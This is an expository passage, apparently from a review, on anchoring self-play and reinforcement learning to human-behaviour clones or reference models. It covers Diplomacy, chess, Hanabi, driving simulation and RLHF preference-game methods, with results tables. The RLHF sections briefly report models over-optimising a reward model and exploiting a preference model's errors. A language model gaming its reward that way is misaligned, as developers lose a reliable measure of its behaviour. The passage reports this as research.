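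An agent can model people this way without playing like them. During the calculation, it draws λ for itself from the same distribution as for everyone else, because the other players don't know that it is different. It then plays the policy computed for a small λ. In the Diplomacy tests, the agent modelled all the players with the four types above and used λ = 0.0001 for its own moves. On the first turn it used stronger pulls, with λ = 0.01 for its own moves, to produce more varied and human-like openings.

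If the agent has λ = 0 and the others have an infinite λ, the agent plays a best response to the clone. If everyone has λ = 0, the calculation is a search for an ordinary equilibrium. DiL-piKL falls between these cases because it models opponents who keep human habits but avoid the clone's worst blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' current policies converge to the unique regularised equilibrium of the game with types, even though each player sees only sampled actions. The proof does not cover games with seven players.

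### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train Diplodocus, which has the same basic training cycle as DORA. On each turn of a self-play game, a policy network suggests actions for every player and a value network estimates the results of combining them. DORA then uses regret matching, an unanchored algorithm, to compute policies for that turn. The policy network learns to suggest the actions in those policies, and the value network learns to predict the value of the positions those actions lead to.

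Diplodocus replaces regret matching with DiL-piKL and keeps a fixed human clone as the anchor throughout training, so its value network learns what positions are worth when play continues in a strong but human-like way. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with player types λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with λ = 0.01 and 0.1. For comparison, they also trained BRBot, an approximate best response to players who behave almost exactly like the clone.

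The main test was an anonymous no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Every game had one program and six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and ranks based on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength and starting country. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including programs, who played at least five games.

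| Participant | Average score | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap of about 14 points between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

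The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in tests among programs, where Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of 1 point. However, five of the eight reference programs in that pool used DiL-piKL, so the pool may have favoured an agent trained with the same method.

Three expert players also reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which was which. Each expert named one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. Two rated Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, and the third called it very weak.

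The experts' comments on the other programs help explain the scores. In one game, DORA repeatedly seemed to rely on Russia not attacking, and an expert concluded that it misjudged what people were likely to do. BRBot offered support to almost everyone at once, so the other players could not tell from its offers whom it was likely to work with.

### Starting from human play is not enough

A simpler approach is to start self-play from the clone without an anchor. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tried this in a program called DNVI, which uses DORA's training method but starts with policy and value networks trained on human games.

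Bakhtin and colleagues tested DNVI, DORA and Diplodocus-High at successive points in training. They measured how well each policy network predicted the moves in about 630 human games, and how much each program scored against six copies of a human-like search program. Only Diplodocus-High, the anchored program, stayed close to human play. Its score also rose substantially, and DNVI and DORA ended up far behind on both measures.

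Part of the reason is that a starting point acts like an anchor that weakens during training. If payoffs were fixed, stopping early would work as well as a lasting anchor. But in self-play the payoffs change because all the copies drift together, and the value network learns from games between them. A move that people would punish can start to look good because none of the copies punishes it any more.

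A variant called DNVI-NPU supports this explanation. It trained a new policy network but did not use it to generate self-play games, which limited the drift. It scored 20% in the pool of programs, while DNVI scored 15% and DORA 13%. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, it predicted 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

The training curves do not completely isolate the anchor's effect, because Diplodocus also used a different equilibrium-finding algorithm from DORA and DNVI. But drift also appeared with another learning method. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a 2019 program by Paquette's group that started from a clone and then trained with actor-critic learning, a form of policy-gradient training. It became stronger among self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people.

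### Cicero and negotiation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every turn, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to this version with a program called Cicero. Its anchor is a clone that predicts each player's actions from the conversation as well as the board, so a single message can change the anchor.

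In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet, and pulls back its own forces. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts a roughly 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England demands that France also abandon two important positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because the full concession would leave it too exposed.

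When another player promises Cicero an action, that action becomes more likely under the anchor, and the payoff calculation makes it less likely again if breaking the promise would benefit that player. Cicero therefore doesn't need to decide whether each message is a lie. It runs this calculation separately with each player, using only the conversation the two share, so that someone who is about to be attacked isn't modelled as if they had read the attackers' messages.

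Cicero chooses its own action by maximising u(a) + λ · log τ(a), where u(a) is the action's expected score, τ(a) is its probability under the anchor, and λ = 0.003. An action with an anchor probability of one in a thousand needs an expected score about 0.019 higher to be chosen over an action with a probability of one half. Cicero uses a larger λ to predict other players, so it predicts that they will follow human habits but can depart from those habits itself when following them would lower its expected score too much.

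Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained the value network without dialogue. To preserve the effects of negotiation, they used one anchor for the combined actions of all seven players. Suppose two neighbours attack together half the time and both hold back otherwise. Separate anchors would predict that exactly one attacks in half of all cases, although this never happens. A joint anchor retains the coordination that conversation produced in the human games.

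Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, against opponents who were not told that they faced a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament in the league. These results show that an anchored planner can work in a program that negotiates with people, but they do not measure the anchor's contribution. Cicero also had a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters and several filters for bad messages, and no version without the anchor played in the league.

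### Diplomacy and chess since Cicero

More recent Diplomacy work has focused on strength. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy by imitating the results of anchored search. An older model trained to imitate human players first played games, and then served as the anchor for piKL-Hedge, which produced the policies used to fine-tune the language model. The anchor therefore shaped the training examples, but the language model was not penalised for departing from human play.

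DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time. To reproduce the anchored policy over complete sets of orders, it must account for all the ways of completing the set when it values each order, weighted by their payoffs and anchor probabilities. The same correction makes the whole-plan quantal rule work one decision at a time. The correction made a large difference against six copies of the older clone, where DipLLM scored 29.4% and a fine-tuned model that chose all its orders at once scored 0.8%.

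In a pool of programs playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with standard errors of at most 0.3 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. The matches did not include negotiation, which Cicero was built for. The researchers did not test DipLLM against people here or measure how well it predicts human moves, so the results concern only its strength.

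Chess research has improved move prediction more, mostly by building better clones. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves on a test set of 884,049 positions from online blitz games. The original Maia models predict 51.6% of the same moves. Maia-3 uses no search, so its 5.5-point gain came from a better network and training data, compared with at most 1.1 points from anchored search in the experiments of Jacob and colleagues. Allie, a larger human-trained model from 2025, predicts 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it.

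Search still helps to predict the strongest players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) keeps Maia-3 fixed and uses a conventional chess engine to evaluate its 16 most likely moves. A small network then adds an adjustment to each move's log-probability. Matilda learns these adjustments from human games, so the engine's evaluations can count for more in positions where strong players calculate. In the anchored formula, the adjustment would instead be Q(a)/λ, the same function of value in every position. Matilda has no KL penalty, but its adjustments are zero before training, so it starts out identical to Maia-3.

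Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on blitz games by people rated 3000 or higher. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained matched models with and without the engine's evaluations. The evaluations reduced prediction error (negative log-likelihood) by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% above 3000. Part of this trend may arise because Maia-3's adjustment for players' ratings becomes unreliable above about 2600.

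Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but this is weak evidence about the value of search at that level, because the blitz positions for those players had no engine evaluations. A parallel experiment in Go compared groups with search available for all of them. Search made almost no difference to predictions for strong amateurs, but it reduced the error for professionals by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and 2.2% in games from 2025. Professionals could not yet study with superhuman programs in 2014–15, so the similar gains suggest that search captures their own calculation.

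## How much human data does an anchor need, and can written rules replace it?

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. The deck has five colours of ten cards each, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to play each colour in ascending order. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Each correct play earns a point, up to 25, but a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero.

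A hint in Hanabi carries little information by itself, so players give it extra meaning. Many experienced players use a colour hint for "play this card" and a number hint for "keep this card", although the opposite code would work equally well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining such a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Agents trained by self-play score well together but fail with partners trained separately, because each group has its own code.

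### piKL3: a partner built from 240,000 games

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a Hanabi partner called piKL3 on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. They began with behavioural cloning. The clone predicted 63.6% of human moves and averaged 19.7 points with a copy of itself. They then applied the anchored search developed for Diplomacy in three steps:

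1. Build a better model of people. A search program played 250,000 new games with the clone as its anchor. Each player drew its own pull strength, with values centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10, to represent different levels of skill. A new network learned to imitate these games, with the pull strength as an input. It scored between 21.8 and 22.7 with itself, doing better at weaker pulls.
2. Train a partner for that model. The agent learned a best response to the new network, but chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · log τ(a), where τ is the original clone and λ = 0.1. An action to which the clone gives a probability of 0.01 therefore has to be worth 0.39 points more than one with a probability of 0.5.
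3. Search during play. The anchor in this step is the agent from step 2, and the pull is strong (λ = 2). If that agent gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.05, the search has to value the second about 5.8 points higher before the two are equally attractive. Only disastrous mistakes, such as a wrong play that ends the game, cost that much.

A cloned partner has learned how people respond to familiar moves, but it responds arbitrarily to strange ones. Without the anchor in step 2, a best response can learn to exploit these arbitrary responses. Hu and colleagues trained an unanchored best response for comparison. It scored 23.2 with the clone, and they suspected that it had overfitted to the clone's flaws.

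In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with a human expert, one with the unanchored agent and one with piKL3, without knowing which was which. The table gives average scores and omits a separate row for two newcomers to the game.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the unanchored agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
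| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents did better than the human experts overall, though the standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points make the size of the lead uncertain. The two agents' scores were too close to tell which was better. Human experts were by far the best partners for each other, probably because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions.

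The second experiment paired experts alternately with the two agents, for up to 20 games each. piKL3 averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and had perfect scores in 32% of them, while the unanchored agent averaged 21.2 over 111 games and had perfect scores in 23%. The p-values were 0.097 for the difference in averages and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games, so the evidence for piKL3's advantage is suggestive. The experiment tested the three steps only in combination, because Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test them separately.

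They name the need for a large dataset as the method's main limitation. Step 1 was also expensive, taking 500 GPUs for 42 hours.

### Hanabi with fewer games

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested what agents can learn from much less. They released 1,858 two-player games and kept back a collection of 101,096, from which they built "human proxies" as test partners. Each proxy is itself an anchored agent that started as a clone of the full collection and then trained by self-play with a pull towards that clone. The self-play training cut the share of games scoring zero from 11% to 0.1% for one proxy and from 18% to 0.04% for the other, but their accuracy in predicting human moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points.

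The table gives average scores with the proxies. Other-Play and off-belief learning are methods designed to work with unfamiliar partners.

| Training method | Human games used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0 | 10.2 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.9 |
| Off-belief learning | 0 | 21.0 |
| Clone only | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 |
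| Best response to a clone | 101,096 | 22.6 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone (the proxies themselves) | 101,096 | 22.8 |

With the small dataset, the anchor improved on plain self-play by less than three points. The clone it was based on predicted human moves reasonably well. Its loss of 0.86 on unseen games is equivalent to giving each human move a probability of about 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the proxies. But a game lasts about 65 turns and the third mistake reduces the score to zero, so a clone that is moderately worse at each turn can be useless over a whole game.

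The last row makes anchored self-play look better than it is, because the proxies were playing with partners made in the same way from the same data. The two rows for best responses are a fairer guide to the value of data, and in those rows 54 times as many games added 3.2 points. Anchored self-play evidently did not extract all the useful information in the small dataset. The ranking reversed in the three-player game, where anchored self-play scored 14.0 points and the best response scored 11.9.

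Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small dataset. It also uses a reference policy, but to determine what agents believe rather than how they act. Each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the reference policy had made them. If that policy moves at random, a hint reveals only its literal content, so no secret code can develop. Each later round of training uses the previous round's policy as the reference, so conventions build up in a predictable order. Other-Play instead prevents codes that depend on arbitrary labels, such as treating red differently from blue.

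How much such methods gain from human data depends on their partners. When paired with the proxies, a best response trained on the full collection scored only 1.6 points more than off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues, whose data came from a more mixed group of players, report that their agents scored about 23 with a similar clone, while methods without human data scored about 16. Both comparisons use clones or proxies in place of people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that success between AI agents does not necessarily predict success with people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that their proxies still need to be tested against human players.

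### Thirty minutes of driving

Anchors for driving have needed far less data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned 30 minutes of human driving, taken from 200 traffic scenes of nine seconds each, and used the clone as an anchor for self-play. They tested the result in 10,000 other scenes in which the agent controlled one vehicle and all the others followed their recorded paths. The anchored agent collided in 14.7% of tests, compared with 27.3% for plain self-play. Both rates are high, and the simulator was too slow for them to find out whether more training or more data would have lowered the rates.

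Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea with 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving. They trained four anchors, on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each scene they used only the vehicle that made the recording, because its path was measured most accurately. They kept the reward sparse, giving only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The pull strength was 0.075 throughout. Each run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

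The main test again used replayed traffic, in 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. The score is the share of scenes in which the agent reached its destination without having any collision or leaving the road. For comparison, the researchers tested SMART, a leading imitation model with extra training to keep it close to recorded behaviour.

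| Training | Human data | Score | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | none | 0.967 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 0.941 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.973 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.976 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
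| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 0.379 | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 0.654 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Agents anchored with 30 minutes of human data had at-fault collisions at a third of the rate of unanchored agents, and at less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on the full dataset. Beyond 30 minutes, the differences in at-fault collisions were within the margins of error. The overall score improved much less than the collision rate because the anchored agents left the road more often.

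The 10-minute anchor made the agent worse overall. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose and the score dropped from 0.967 to 0.941. This anchor's loss on unseen driving was three times that of the 30-minute anchor, so it often gave high probability to the wrong action. The KL(τ, π) penalty also makes the agent slow to drop the anchor's mistakes. Self-play can correct many of these mistakes, since the 30-minute clone scored only 0.371 driving alone, but it seems unable to make up for an anchor that is too bad.

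The anchored agent's collisions were also milder. In the 10,000 scenes, about 50 of the unanchored agent's at-fault collisions changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with one of the anchored agent's. This may be partly because the anchored agent drove more slowly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds to complete a scene, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored agent. Training an unanchored agent to drive at the same pace would show how much of the safety gain comes from speed alone.

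The figure of 30 minutes covers only the driving that the anchor imitates. Self-play also used road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which amount to 125 hours of recordings. When self-play used only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to 14%. Maps, starting positions and destinations are cheaper to collect than clean demonstrations, but a developer with only half an hour of recordings could not reproduce the result.

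### What replayed traffic can test

Replayed vehicles do not react to the agent. They may hit it from behind, so the study separates out at-fault collisions. The test also involves no driver who must predict the agent's next move, so it does not show whether a person would find the agent's driving predictable.

An agent can even specialise in the replay test. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly among replayed vehicles had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%, lower than any anchored self-play agent. The same agents did worse when they controlled every vehicle in the scene. Agents can therefore have a low collision rate in replay and still coordinate poorly when drivers respond to each other.

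The researchers also looked at the 200 scenes where vehicles' paths crossed most often. In replayed traffic, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions in these scenes from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the other vehicles instead reacted to the car in front, following a simple rule for keeping their distance, the reduction was smaller, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the overall score did not improve (0.890 with the anchor and 0.893 without). Neither kind of traffic can replace human drivers, and the study does not show how far its results apply to real roads.

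### A large traffic model as the anchor

The opposite approach is to use the best available model of traffic. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to a pretrained model that predicts the movements of all vehicles from a view of the whole scene. The trained agent sees only its surroundings. It has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth of the traffic model's size, and simulates scenes about ten times as fast. This is useful because the researchers wanted to create realistic traffic for testing other driving software.

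The SPACeR study measured realism with Waymo's benchmark, which compares simulated driving with recorded driving. Plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the traffic model 0.766. An agent anchored to a small clone, as in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's work, scored only 0.716. In the later study by Cornelisse and colleagues, anchoring to a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data brought no further gain. The two studies used different simulators, and the later one trained for 20 times as many steps, so comparing them does not show whether a large traffic model makes a better anchor than a small clone.

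Chang and colleagues found that the quality of the traffic model mattered little. The agent still scored 0.732 with a version about a tenth of the size, which scored only 0.636 on its own. The experiment varied the size of the model, not the amount of driving it had learned from, but the result fits the finding that an anchor can be much worse than the agent it guides.

They also tried rewarding the agent for actions that the traffic model considers likely, without a KL penalty. This lowered realism slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69 in their ablation, while the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. The average of that reward is

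Σ π(a) · log τ(a) = −KL(π, τ) − H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The reward therefore includes the usual pull towards the anchor, but also a penalty on randomness, which pushes the agent towards the single most likely action. Human drivers vary, so a policy without that variety looks less realistic.

### Rules in place of recordings

Designers can also specify good behaviour directly, which in driving has usually meant adding terms to the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, a self-play driving system that needed nine individually tuned reward terms, plus random variations in the simulation, to produce natural driving. Their anchor replaces this tuning with a short recording. They did not compare the two approaches directly, so they show that the anchor saves labour but not that it makes driving safer.

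Written instructions can also supply an anchor. In the game with five balls, Hu and Sadigh found that agents with an instruction-based anchor learned the natural code in all ten training runs, while ordinary learning produced arbitrary codes. They then wrote two instructions for Hanabi. One was to play the cards that the agent's partner points out by colour, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. The other was the same, but for numbers.

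For each combination of a partner's last move and a possible reply, the researchers asked the language model, GPT-3.5, whether the instruction called for that reply. This did not require the model to understand Hanabi. A "yes" made the action e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the anchor as a "no" did. At the initial pull strength of 0.15, the agent therefore chose between actions as if following the rule were worth an extra 0.15 points. The researchers halved the pull four times during training, which reduced this bonus to less than 0.01 points. A hand-written bonus in the reward could have much the same effect, but the designer would need to program the rule instead of writing it as a sentence.

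The agents learned to favour the type of hint in their instruction, at almost no cost in strength. With copies of themselves they averaged 23.8 and 23.9 points, compared with 24.0 for an agent without an anchor. Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without an anchor | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
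| Anchored agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Anchored agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The anchor did not help people who did not know the rule. It helped by giving the agent a policy that could be described in a few sentences, so people could learn the convention before the game. No one in the experiment read a description of the unanchored agent's habits, though one might also have helped. Those habits would have been harder to summarise because the agent mixed both kinds of hint.

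The language model's mistakes did little damage. With a simpler instruction, it got about 3% of the answers wrong, yet the resulting agents played almost perfectly with those trained on the original wording. Performance held up even when the researchers flipped 10–15% of the answers at random. However, adding the anchor to an agent after training raised its score with an instructed partner by less than 0.2 points. The rest of the agents' play fits the rule only if both players learn with the anchor.

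Real conventions are more complicated than these two instructions. Dizdarević and colleagues collected games from players who follow the H-group conventions, a large written set of strategies that players learn in stages. When the researchers gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a description of these conventions and had it choose moves directly, its score with the proxies rose from 5.4 to 9.9, still below plain self-play.

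In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) used newer language models as coding agents, which can write and run programs. They gave an agent the first level of the H-group conventions and asked it to write a Hanabi player, which it tested in self-play and revised. When paired with a bot that follows the same conventions, the finished programs did better than earlier methods, but when paired with copies of themselves they were weaker than the best learned agents. The researchers then trained agents by self-play with a pull towards the program's moves. These agents were about as strong as the best learned ones, and had the highest scores in the study with both the convention-following bot and the proxies trained on human games.

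The written rules thus took the place of recorded games. They still draw on human experience, because a community of players worked them out over many games before writing them down. They also suit the proxies unusually well, because everyone in the proxies' training data followed the same conventions, whereas the mixed population on BoardGameArena has no shared rulebook.

Coding agents can sometimes cooperate without written conventions. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, Chirra and colleagues gave them only the game's rules and the aim of working well with unknown partners. The programs they wrote in separate runs cooperated with each other better than agents from earlier methods did on all six kitchen layouts. On one layout, programs written with GPT-6 Astra scored 191, compared with 112 for the best earlier method. But separate runs of one language model share the same background knowledge,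 so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence that they would agree with people.

### Why driving seems to need less data than Hanabi

The difference remains when both datasets are measured in decisions. Thirty minutes of driving at ten decisions per second contains 18,000 decisions, and consecutive ones are nearly identical. The small Hanabi dataset contains about 120,000 moves, but an anchor made from it helped little.

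One explanation is that agents have less to learn from people in driving than in Hanabi. Self-play without human data already completed 97% of the replayed scenes, because agents can learn most of what a driver needs from crashes and missed destinations. The anchor mainly had to adjust pace, spacing and willingness to give way. In Hanabi, self-play without human data scored 10 out of 25 with the proxies, and agents can't work out from the rules which code the proxies use. The success of written conventions supports this explanation, since it suggests that the agents lacked the code itself, which fits in a short text. A direct test would use a game where the designer can change only the number of equally good codes, such as Lerer and Peysakhovich's signalling game. If this explanation is right, agents should need more human data as the number of codes grows.

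Misunderstandings also do more damage in Hanabi, since three wrong plays cancel all the points. Rescoring the existing games so that teams keep their points would measure this effect. The effect probably accounts for only part of the gap. A minority of zeros affects the median score much less than the average, and the median was still only 15 for the agent anchored to the small dataset, compared with 23 for the proxies.

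The driving test may also be too easy to reveal a need for more data, because replayed cars ignore the agent, whereas a Hanabi proxy has to interpret the agent's hints. If so, anchors trained on more data should help most in scenes with a lot of interaction. In the 200 hardest scenes, going from 30 minutes to 30 hours of data raised the score from 0.931 to 0.949. That removed about a quarter of the failures, the same proportion as in the full test, so there is no sign of such a need in replay. Ruling it out would require a test with human drivers in the simulator and anchors trained on different amounts of data.

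The training methods differ as well. The driving agents practised for 20 billion steps, and in Hanabi, using the same games, the best response scored 19.4 points while anchored self-play scored 12.8. The most useful missing experiment is therefore a learning curve for Hanabi like the one for driving, with the same anchored method, the same partners and a long training run at each dataset size between 1,858 and 101,096 games. If a few thousand games were enough after longer training, the apparent difference between the two domains would be mostly due to method, but if scores kept rising up to 100,000 games, the cause would have to be Hanabi itself.

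## What does the reference model do when language models are trained as players?

A language model first learns to imitate text, much as the clones for chess and Hanabi learned to imitate games. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers so as to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. The anchor is the model from before this stage, which developers call the reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, most RLHF programs as of 2026 use a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to it. Without a restraint of this kind, a model can over-optimise its reward until it writes nonsense.

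RLHF in this form has only one player, and a single score per answer cannot represent every pattern of preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three groups of people. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. If the groups are equally large, a randomly chosen person prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, each with probability 2/3, so no answer beats both others.

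Now suppose the first group makes up 30% of people and the others 35% each. A then has the best average record, so a reward model scores it slightly higher, and a language model that only maximises the score always answers A. But a random person would choose B over A with probability 0.65. If the first group were slightly larger than the others, the language model would always answer B instead.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. Two policies each produce an answer, and each policy's payoff is its probability of winning. The payoffs add to 1, so the theory of zero-sum games applies. With groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium policy gives A and B with probability 0.35 each and C with probability 0.30, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. Munos and colleagues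 argue that such a mixture represents a divided population better than a single answer. The mixture also changes smoothly with the sizes of the groups.

### Nash learning with a reference model

With the penalty included, a policy π playing against π′ receives

P(π beats π′) − λ · KL(π, τ) + λ · KL(π′, τ),

where τ is the reference model. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model may be accurate only for answers like those the reference model writes, and developers may want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls it a quantal response equilibrium, although the anchor here is a language model and not uniform play.

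The three-answer cycle shows how the reference biases the result. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the reference model answers A 80% of the time, B 10% and C 10%. The last column gives the win rate of the best opponent.

| Pull strength λ | A | B | C | Best opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model itself | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 61.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 59.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 50.8% |
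| Limit as λ falls to 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.0% |

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model: m(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ηλ) · τ(y)^(ηλ).
2. Estimate each answer's probability of beating an answer drawn from this mixture.
3. Make the new policy proportional to m(y) · exp( η · P(y beats m) ).

Magnetic mirror descent makes almost the same update as Nash-MD, but its opponent is the current policy instead of the mixture. If the step size η shrinks as 2/(λ(t + 2)), the divergence from the regularised equilibrium to Nash-MD's current policy is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)) after T updates. At λ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after 80,000 updates. Magnetic mirror descent has a much stronger guarantee. In the same game, with one half subtracted from the payoffs, its error bound halves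 every 18 updates.

Later methods extend this approach or speed it up. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) applies the mixture to whole conversations and also proves convergence to the regularised equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reaches that equilibrium at a linear rate without solving a separate optimisation problem at every step, but it needs two updates to move the policy once.

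A program cannot calculate with every possible answer, so the practical version of Nash-MD samples one answer from the current model and one from a mixture of the current and reference models. The reference model's share of the mixture is set between 0 and 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that 0 means self-play and 1 means always playing against the reference. Munos and colleagues tried eight values on a text-summarising task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge.

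| Reference model's share of the opponent | Wins against the reference model | Wins against the self-play model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference only) | 94.3% | 21.1% |

The model trained only against the reference beat it less often than any other version. It had probably learned to exploit errors that the preference model, but not PaLM 2, makes in comparisons with that one opponent. A small share of the reference seems to help, but the results go up and down as the share rises from 0 to 0.5, so the best value is uncertain. The version with a share of 0.125 beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution against taking this as evidence that their method is better,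 since the two models learned from different kinds of feedback model.

### Moving the reference, or removing it

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the regularised equilibrium does not reflect people's true preferences. Their method, MPO, periodically resets the reference to the current policy, as R-NaD does, aiming for an equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

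The practical program differs from R-NaD in one important way. To save memory, it keeps the opponent as well as the reference fixed between resets. Solving each round exactly would then give

π_new(y) proportional to π_old(y) · exp( P(y beats π_old)/λ ),

which is the exponential rule that circles in matching pennies, with a step size of 1/λ. The experiments ran for only three or four rounds, too few for circling to be a concern.

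Wang and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B for safety. A separate model rated the harmfulness of its answers to one set of prompts, and the average rating fell from 6.37 to −11.38 over three rounds. GPT-4o rated the final model better than the starting one in 79.5% of comparisons and worse in 9.6%. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts lowered the average harmfulness rating only to −4.18, and GPT-4o rated the resulting model better in 30.1% of comparisons. General ability changed much less. Over four rounds with Llama-3-8B, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, while the score on one reasoning benchmark fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

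In an ablation, the model did clearly worse when the reference stayed fixed throughout training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the bias of the regularised equilibrium. But at the same λ, a fixed reference also limits how far the model can move over the whole of training, so the pull may have been too strong.

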